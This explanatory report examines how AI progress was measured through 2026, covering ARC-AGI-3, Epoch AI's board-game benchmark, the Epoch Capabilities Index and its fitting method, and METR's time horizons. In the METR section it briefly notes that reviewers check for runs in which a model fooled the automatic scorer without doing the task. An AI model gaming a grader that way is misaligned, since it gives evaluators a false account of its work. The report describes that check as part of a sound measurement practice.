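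The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up, so the standard is somewhat better than a typical person's play.

In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's system, which keeps a model's earlier reasoning. In a similar run with that system, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

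The model and the games were the same in both setups, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes mostly from memory. In the standard setup, Astra may have worked out a rule and then lost part of it. Anyone who compares models with people has to decide which setup is fairer, and that choice changes Astra's score by 37 points.

The jump from below 1% could have come from steady improvement, and doesn't mean that models became sixty times better at learning. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games at first with far more actions than people need, and to become efficient later. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement that lets a model understand a game can therefore raise its score from almost nothing to most of the points.

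OpenAI's setup is now close to saturating ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but did not claim that it matches people in general. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real problems lack.

### Earthborne Rangers and learning from practice

EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, shows how quickly claims about what models can't do may go out of date. The game is so obscure that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The part Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

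Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. An expert achieved 20 objectives, far more than any model. The models kept choosing similar sets of cards and tired their characters out early in each game day. A detailed strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions. Each player, human or AI, was allowed eight practice playthroughs, and the better of two final playthroughs counted. The best person achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by September a leading model performed better on average than the median person, and that models sometimes equalled the best person.

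GPT-6 Astra found that one card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises the researcher's work. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could discover a single trick. The ban made little difference to several earlier models that Epoch AI checked, since none of them had worked out how to exploit the card.

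A model might play well from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after practice with its score in another run without practice. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

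The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models. Epoch AI measured people's gains against their first two playthroughs, and people may have tried less hard in those because they knew the scores would not count. The final results also included only 13 people, whom the benchmark's designers had found through people they knew. Still, the earlier finding that models barely learn from experience no longer holds for this game.

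### Why human level is not one point

Programs and models passed people at different things over several decades:

| Task | Compared with | When AI passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The best player | Between 1997 and 2006 |
| Sorting photographs | A trained annotator | 2015 |
| Go | The top-ranked player | 2017 |
| Questions at the level of school science and mathematics | A good 13-to-14-year-old | 2023 to 2024 |
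| Learning the games in ARC-AGI-3 | The median person who finished a level | September 2026 |
| Real work tasks at Epoch AI | An employee | Not by late 2026 |

The chess, Go and photograph programs could each do only one thing, but general models also have uneven abilities. The last row of the table comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

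Human level also depends on which people a model is compared with. A model that learns a game faster than the median person may still be far behind the best person. So "near human level" can describe a model that beats experts at mathematics, matches an average person at a new board game and counts objects in a picture less reliably than a child. Nobody can say when such a model reaches human level overall without first choosing which skills to count and which people to compare it with.

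Different skills also depend on different parts of a model's development. In ADeLe's results, models' knowledge depended mainly on their size, while reasoning was stronger in models that think in writing. When developers shift their effort from one to the other, some skills improve faster and others more slowly. People who follow different tests can then reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made an enormous gain on ARC-AGI-3, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that even within Epoch AI's tests, Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

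Uneven abilities can also make progress look slow to someone who uses AI for a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps that all have to go right, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 50% of the time at the tenth. It completes the job 46% of the time. If developers cut its error rate on each of the nine strong steps from 1% to 0.1%, that figure rises only to 50%. It rises to 82% if they instead raise the success rate on the weak step to 90%.

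## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many tests into one score

No single test covers the span from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. Early models fail almost everything on the hard tests, and recent ones get almost everything right on the easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins tests that cover different parts of the span. It estimates each model's latent ability as one score, using whichever tests the model has taken.

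### How overlapping results put models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's discrimination. The formula adds discrimination to the Rasch model and applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

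On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a model that scores 88% has odds of about 7.3 to 1, or log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% has log-odds of −1, so its ability is 1 unit below the difficulty. The two models are about 3 units apart. If the discrimination were 2, each unit of ability would change the log-odds by 2, and the same scores would put the models only 1.5 units apart.

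Two models that have no test in common can still be compared through a third model. Suppose both tests below have a discrimination of 1, and set model A's ability at zero:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

A scores 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also zero. B is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard test, which gives B an ability of 2 and the hard test a difficulty of 3. C is 1 unit above the hard test, so C's ability is 4.

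Real discriminations are unknown, so researchers estimate them from the same results. If two models are 2 units apart according to most tests but 4 log-odds apart on one, that test probably has a discrimination of about 2. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so each model had scores on seven or eight tests on average. Their program started with every ability and difficulty at zero, predicted all the scores, and then adjusted the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to minimize the errors. It also slightly penalized extreme values. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume that abilities rise steadily over time.

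The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

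### One number for many skills

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of its errors were systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

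A model's overall score depends partly on the mix of tests. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee put it at 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. At the recent rate of progress, that six-point gap is about five months' improvement.

People fit on the scale much less well than models do. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to place people on the scale using four skills instead of one, because no single number can put people and models in the right order on both kinds of test. So no point on the ECI corresponds to human level. The index can show whether growth slowed during the years when models were overtaking people at one task after another, but not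 whether it slowed at a particular human standard.

### The scores and the yearly rate

These are some of the models that held the highest score, with figures from Epoch AI's September 2026 data and, for the last two, its November newsletter:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
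| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score has risen by 48 points in three years and eight months, from 126 for the original GPT-4 to 174, or about 13 points a year. A rise "from 122 to 174" instead starts from the score of a June 2023 update to GPT-4. Counting from that update gives 52 points, or about 15 a year. The original GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

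Both averages hide a change of pace. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The September 2026 update instead divides models by type, and finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 among reasoning models. The two analyses also cover different periods, since the update leaves out models from before 2023. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI said it left them out because sparse data made their scores too noisy.

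On 9 November 2025, the best score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. Exactly a year later, Fable 5.2 reached 174, a gain of 24 points. But Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to 153 nine days into that year, and the gain from there is 21. A line fitted through many models depends less on the choice of start date. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, predicted about 168 for the day Fable 5.2 came out, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. Epoch AI notes that it beat the trend but calls it "just one data point".

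Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Astra scored 166 at first and 169 two months later, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two scores, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. It also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance for Claude Opus 5.5.

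Saturation remains a problem even when tests are joined into one score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, uses a simplified version of the index to work out how much one result reveals. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on the same test.

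Perfect scores are harder still to handle, because no finite ability gives 100% on a logistic curve, so whoever fits the curve has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. Using 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index. As models master more of the hardest tests, their index scores will depend increasingly on such choices until Epoch AI adds harder tests.

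### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

A line that seems to bend upwards may be a straight line with some noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined this with four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on the individual questions of several benchmarks
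- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The pace never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at a different pace |
| One line, or two joined at a date the data choose | The pace may change once |
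| Straight line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises in proportion to a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely, including the noise, and still predict badly. The researchers therefore judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the record. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. To check how robust the result was, they repeated the comparison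 with individual models or short stretches of data removed.

How often companies release models can distort a trend, so Epoch AI ran its analyses on four versions of the data. The first included only models that had set a record, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth also used daily scores but drew a sloping line from each record to the next, so that frequent small releases would not look like faster progress. The conclusions were broadly the same in all four.

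Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not tell whether the pace had changed once or was still rising.

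On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Progress on skills that are harder to check may have sped up less, or not at all. The three measures also overlap. For example, FrontierMath problems count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

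The study was also better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. None of the eight curves bends smoothly downwards, so a gradual slowdown could appear only as a less steep second line. Epoch AI also chose the curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well, so the success of the separate lines is less impressive than if someone had proposed them in early 2024. Still, a straight line through the whole period was clearly worse at predicting three of the four measures, and a steady slowdown would have made it predict too much progress, not too little.

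### How much the unit depends on the assumed curve

The study took the scores as given, but Lewis doubts that equal gaps on the index represent equal gaps in ability. The size of the gaps depends on the logistic curve, which the researchers assume. With a discrimination of 1, a rise in test score from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% both count as about one unit. If scores instead rose in a straight line with ability until they reached 100%, the first rise would count as more than three times as large as the second.

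It is hard to tell from the data which of the two is right. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried such a straight line and it fitted as well as the logistic curve. Each accounted for about 86% or 87% of the variation. The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where benchmark results are noisy. Chess statisticians had enough games to settle a similar question. They switched from a bell curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted.

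Lewis considers this a fairly small problem by itself. Another curve might change the gap between two similar models, but the overall picture would look much the same. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted sideways or stretched. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the results would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

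Educational researchers call this way of joining easy and hard tests vertical scaling, and it is difficult even with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. The ECI has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

One of the method's early results looks odd if the units are equal. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 might be twice as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier advance. They suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the older models' scores were unreliable. Lewis thinks no explanation is needed, because the formula's units need not match what people find impressive.

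There is some evidence that the scale tracks something beyond its own formula. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons, which come from a different set of tasks. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. This supports the index as a summary of how models perform, but it doesn't prove that the index's units are equal, because the logarithm of a time horizon may not have equal units either.

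### Whether new tests could have caused the bend of 2024

People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models and those they expect soon. Lewis argues that this could have produced the bend. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks. Most of these tested mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks that reasoning models do best.

A change of tests can look like a change of pace. Suppose, in a simplified case, that models gain 1 unit of knowledge and 3 units of reasoning every year. Tests that depend equally on both will show a gain of 2 units a year. If new tests depend only on reasoning, the measured gain rises to 3 units a year, although neither skill has sped up. This looks the same as faster progress in an index with one number for ability.

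A test that matches the newest models' strengths should also separate them more sharply, so Lewis compared the discriminations of newer and older benchmarks. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had discriminations about 1.5 times as high as older ones, or about 2 times without the penalty on extreme values. Sharper tests would not distort the index if the formula accounted for them correctly, because it divides by the discrimination to convert a score into ability. Lewis worries that the extra sharpness is a sign that the index now measures a different mix of skills than before.

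Lewis finds some support in the other measures. WeirdML, a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, showed no bend. The mathematics index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the later ones. Lewis thinks the bend in this index may be smaller than the ECI's. He suspects that METR's tasks have a similar join between older and newer tests.

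Lewis calls his analysis far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if new benchmarks really were better at telling models apart and the formula handled them properly. It could also result from which models were tested. Most of the results come from recent models, which score near 0% on very hard benchmarks and near 100% on very easy ones, and such extreme scores can make a benchmark look worse at telling models apart than it is. Lewis also chose the 2024 dividing line himself and had to look up some of the release dates.

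Epoch AI's checks make several simpler explanations unlikely. The bend appeared in data that accounted for frequent releases, so they did not cause it. Noise is an unlikely cause because the fitted curve predicted later models' scores well. The mathematics index also bends, and it uses individual questions, so treating a whole benchmark as one item can't be the only cause. But none of these checks holds the mix of skills constant. If all three measures came to depend more on reasoning at about the same time, they would bend together and the bend would still predict later scores well.

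Fitting the index separately to old and new benchmarks might help, but Lewis decided against it because each half would have so little data that a real bend could go undetected. A large set of tasks that stayed the same from 2022 onwards would be better, especially if it included work that developers had not trained for. ADeLe's fixed scales come closest to this, and the best models' scores on most of them rose in straight lines, but its researchers did not try fitting any other curve.

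### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

Comparing companies is another way to test whether the scale is at fault. Nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the bend of 2024 was really a bend in OpenAI's progress. OpenAI sped up, overtook everyone else and set most of the record scores for a while. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025.

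The scores in Epoch AI's data, together with the one for Fable 5.2, bear this out:

| Period | Anthropic's models | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 2 (119.5) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 11 |
| June 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (147) | 13 |
| September 2025 to November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (147) to Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 24 |

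OpenAI's score rose from 129 to 147 in about eight months, between an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic took 15 months to make almost the same gain. If each point above 130 took less real improvement, both companies' scores should have risen faster once they reached 130. Anthropic's hardly sped up, which is evidence against that explanation.

It is weaker evidence against Lewis's explanation. If the newer tests favour reasoning models, a company's scores will rise faster once it puts a lot of effort into training such models, whenever that happens. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's late speed-up could have the same cause as OpenAI's in 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each company's rate roughly doubled only once, even though the record across all companies may look as if the rate doubled twice.

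### Why a real speed-up might not last

If the bend is real and reinforcement learning caused it, some of the extra pace may have come from greatly expanding the method's use from a small base, which a company can do only once.

For example, suppose a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning. It can raise that share to 50% by moving computation away from pretraining, which gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much without any new chips. After that, moving the rest could only double the amount, so reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of computation. Epoch AI finds that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year since 2024. If the company's supply grew at that pace, another 50-fold increase would take more than four years.

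Reinforcement learning would still improve models after that, but more slowly if each gain required multiplying the computation again. Scores on the index would rise quickly and then more slowly. The slowdown would come from a temporary boost running out, but someone who saw only the end of the record might attribute it to AI reaching human level.

This argument depends on figures that companies rarely publish, such as how much of their computation already goes to reinforcement learning. Better methods could also make up for slower growth in computation. As of November 2026, the index showed no sign of the boost running out. The best score among reasoning models rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, and the next two records were above that trend.

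### Signs of a further acceleration in 2026

By the spring of 2026, some people thought that a second speed-up had begun. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking, about two months after that. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that a second speed-up was possible but that it was too early to tell.

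Epoch AI had not scored Mythos on the ECI, but outside estimates put it at about 161, close to the trend, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Mythos looked further ahead on Anthropic's version of the index, where it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version gave more weight to coding and to long tasks that models do on their own.

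Todd considered four explanations for the lead that Mythos seemed to have on such tasks. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after falling behind on the ECI. Second, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. An increase like that brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and a company can't keep repeating it. Third, models might be learning general skills for long tasks. Fourth, AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Either of the last two would mean lasting acceleration. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible but did not rule out the others.

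The revenue data were similarly unclear. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's does. For example, if one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The record ECI score can similarly start rising faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

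Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in the previous four months. Prices would rise if better models were making each chip more valuable, but the increase could also have come from a temporary rise in demand as people took up Anthropic's new coding and office tools.

One sign Todd proposed watching was whether the next one or two big models would beat the trend on the ECI. Claude Fable 5 came out in June and scored 162.5, within a point of the trend, and no model had scored higher when Epoch AI updated its analysis at the start of September. GPT-6 Astra's first score, 166, was also on the trend, but its later score, 169, was about three points above it. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it.

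## Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long people need

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, hours have a meaning outside the measure. They also have a true zero and equal units. Tasks can be any length, so a time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR ran short of long tasks in 2026.

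### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. For the 2025 paper that introduced the method, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four.

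METR then has the model attempt each task six times. A program scores the results, and people check for runs in which the model fooled the program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task. Each doubling of t raises log₂(t) by one, which lowers the model's log-odds of success by b. The formula is a version of the Rasch model in which log₂(t) is the difficulty and b is the discrimination. At the 50% horizon, the log-odds are zero, so b × log₂(t) equals a.

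Suppose b is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 10 hours. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, or about 1.39 in log-odds. To gain 1.39, the task has to be shorter by 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3 doublings, which is a factor of five. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2 hours. The same curve gives the model's chances at other lengths:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
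| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A smaller b makes the curve flatter and widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour, which implies that b was a little under 0.4.

The hours in a 10-hour horizon are the time people need, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on each 10-hour task. When GPT-5 attempted tasks about as long as its own horizon, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

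Task lengths reflect how long a capable newcomer needs, because METR's contractors don't know the project they are working on. An employee who did would need less time. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code.

### The record from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By the time of METR's 2025 paper, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170, with 31 that would take people at least eight hours instead of 14. METR tested 14 models again and recalculated the trend:

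| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, whichever tasks METR used. But when METR changed the tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so reflect a slightly different trend.

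On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that were more open-ended. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

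A doubling every 3.6 months, or 110 days, is about tenfold growth a year. That is faster than the 131-day doubling time for the period since 2023, but slower than the 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024. Because METR measured all three on different tasks or over different periods, they are not good evidence that the pace changed during 2026. They do show that the pace in late 2026 was well above the average since 2019.

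Earlier in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, had estimated that time horizons were recently growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. That slowdown had not appeared by November.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had also expected less. In January she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Extending the long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so Astra reached the top of her likely range more than a month before the end of the year, if a forecast about the old tasks can be compared with a result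 on the new ones.

### How METR ran short of long tasks

As models improved, the uncertainty in their horizons changed like this:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
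| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For the first four models, the top of the interval is about three to four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6, it is more than twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress, far longer than the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

METR needs many tasks that a model often fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%, and by 2026 there were few of them. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With a success rate near 50% on 19 tasks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. In the worked example, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 15 points when it is near 50%. An error of 11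 points is common, and it would move the estimated horizon by about three-quarters of a doubling.

Failures on short tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon, even though being less reliable on easy work shouldn't improve its score. Lewis reports that if one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one slope to the whole range of task lengths. Failures on short tasks make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

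Long tasks also have less reliable human times. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 and used estimates for the rest. The older set had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% just as these tasks came to matter most. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping every task's length at eight hours would reduce the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with the confidence interval.

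*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the older data to test how errors in METR's human times would affect the results. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

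The doubling time is so stable because a constant error in task lengths cancels out. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that depends on a task's length would not cancel out. For example, if the people who did the long tasks were better than those who did the short ones, and finished in half the time the others would have needed, the long tasks would look too short and METR would underestimate how fast horizons had grown. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

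In May 2026, METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* explains that the test of models without written reasoning had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. Until the November update, METR therefore had no reliable horizon for the strongest models, and its chart could not show whether they were improving faster or slower than the trend.

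### Estimating the length of tasks that nobody has timed

Timing several experts on a task that takes a week costs several weeks of expert pay, and some of them will fail or give up. A set of longer tasks therefore has to rely more on estimates. When METR had no usable times, it previously asked experts how long a task would take, or used the time someone had spent checking that the task worked. An expert's estimate can be badly wrong when the work is unfamiliar and takes a week.

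Researchers can also estimate how long a task takes people from how models perform on it. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same kind of item response model as the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks. For tasks with known human times, estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, and found the same exponential growth in horizons as METR.

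In the worked example, a model with a 10-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 has a 23% chance of solving a 40-hour task. If that model solves an untimed task in 23% of its attempts, the straight line implies that the task would take a person 40 hours, so no person has to do the task to estimate its length.

The method takes little effort, but it assumes part of what a horizon is supposed to measure. If researchers estimate the lengths of long tasks from models' success rates, using a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time, then equal gains in ability will always multiply the horizon by the same factor, because the line guarantees it. Beyond the longest timed tasks, the hours would only restate difficulty in more familiar units, without measuring how long people need. Researchers need some timed long tasks to check the line, and few are available.

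### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

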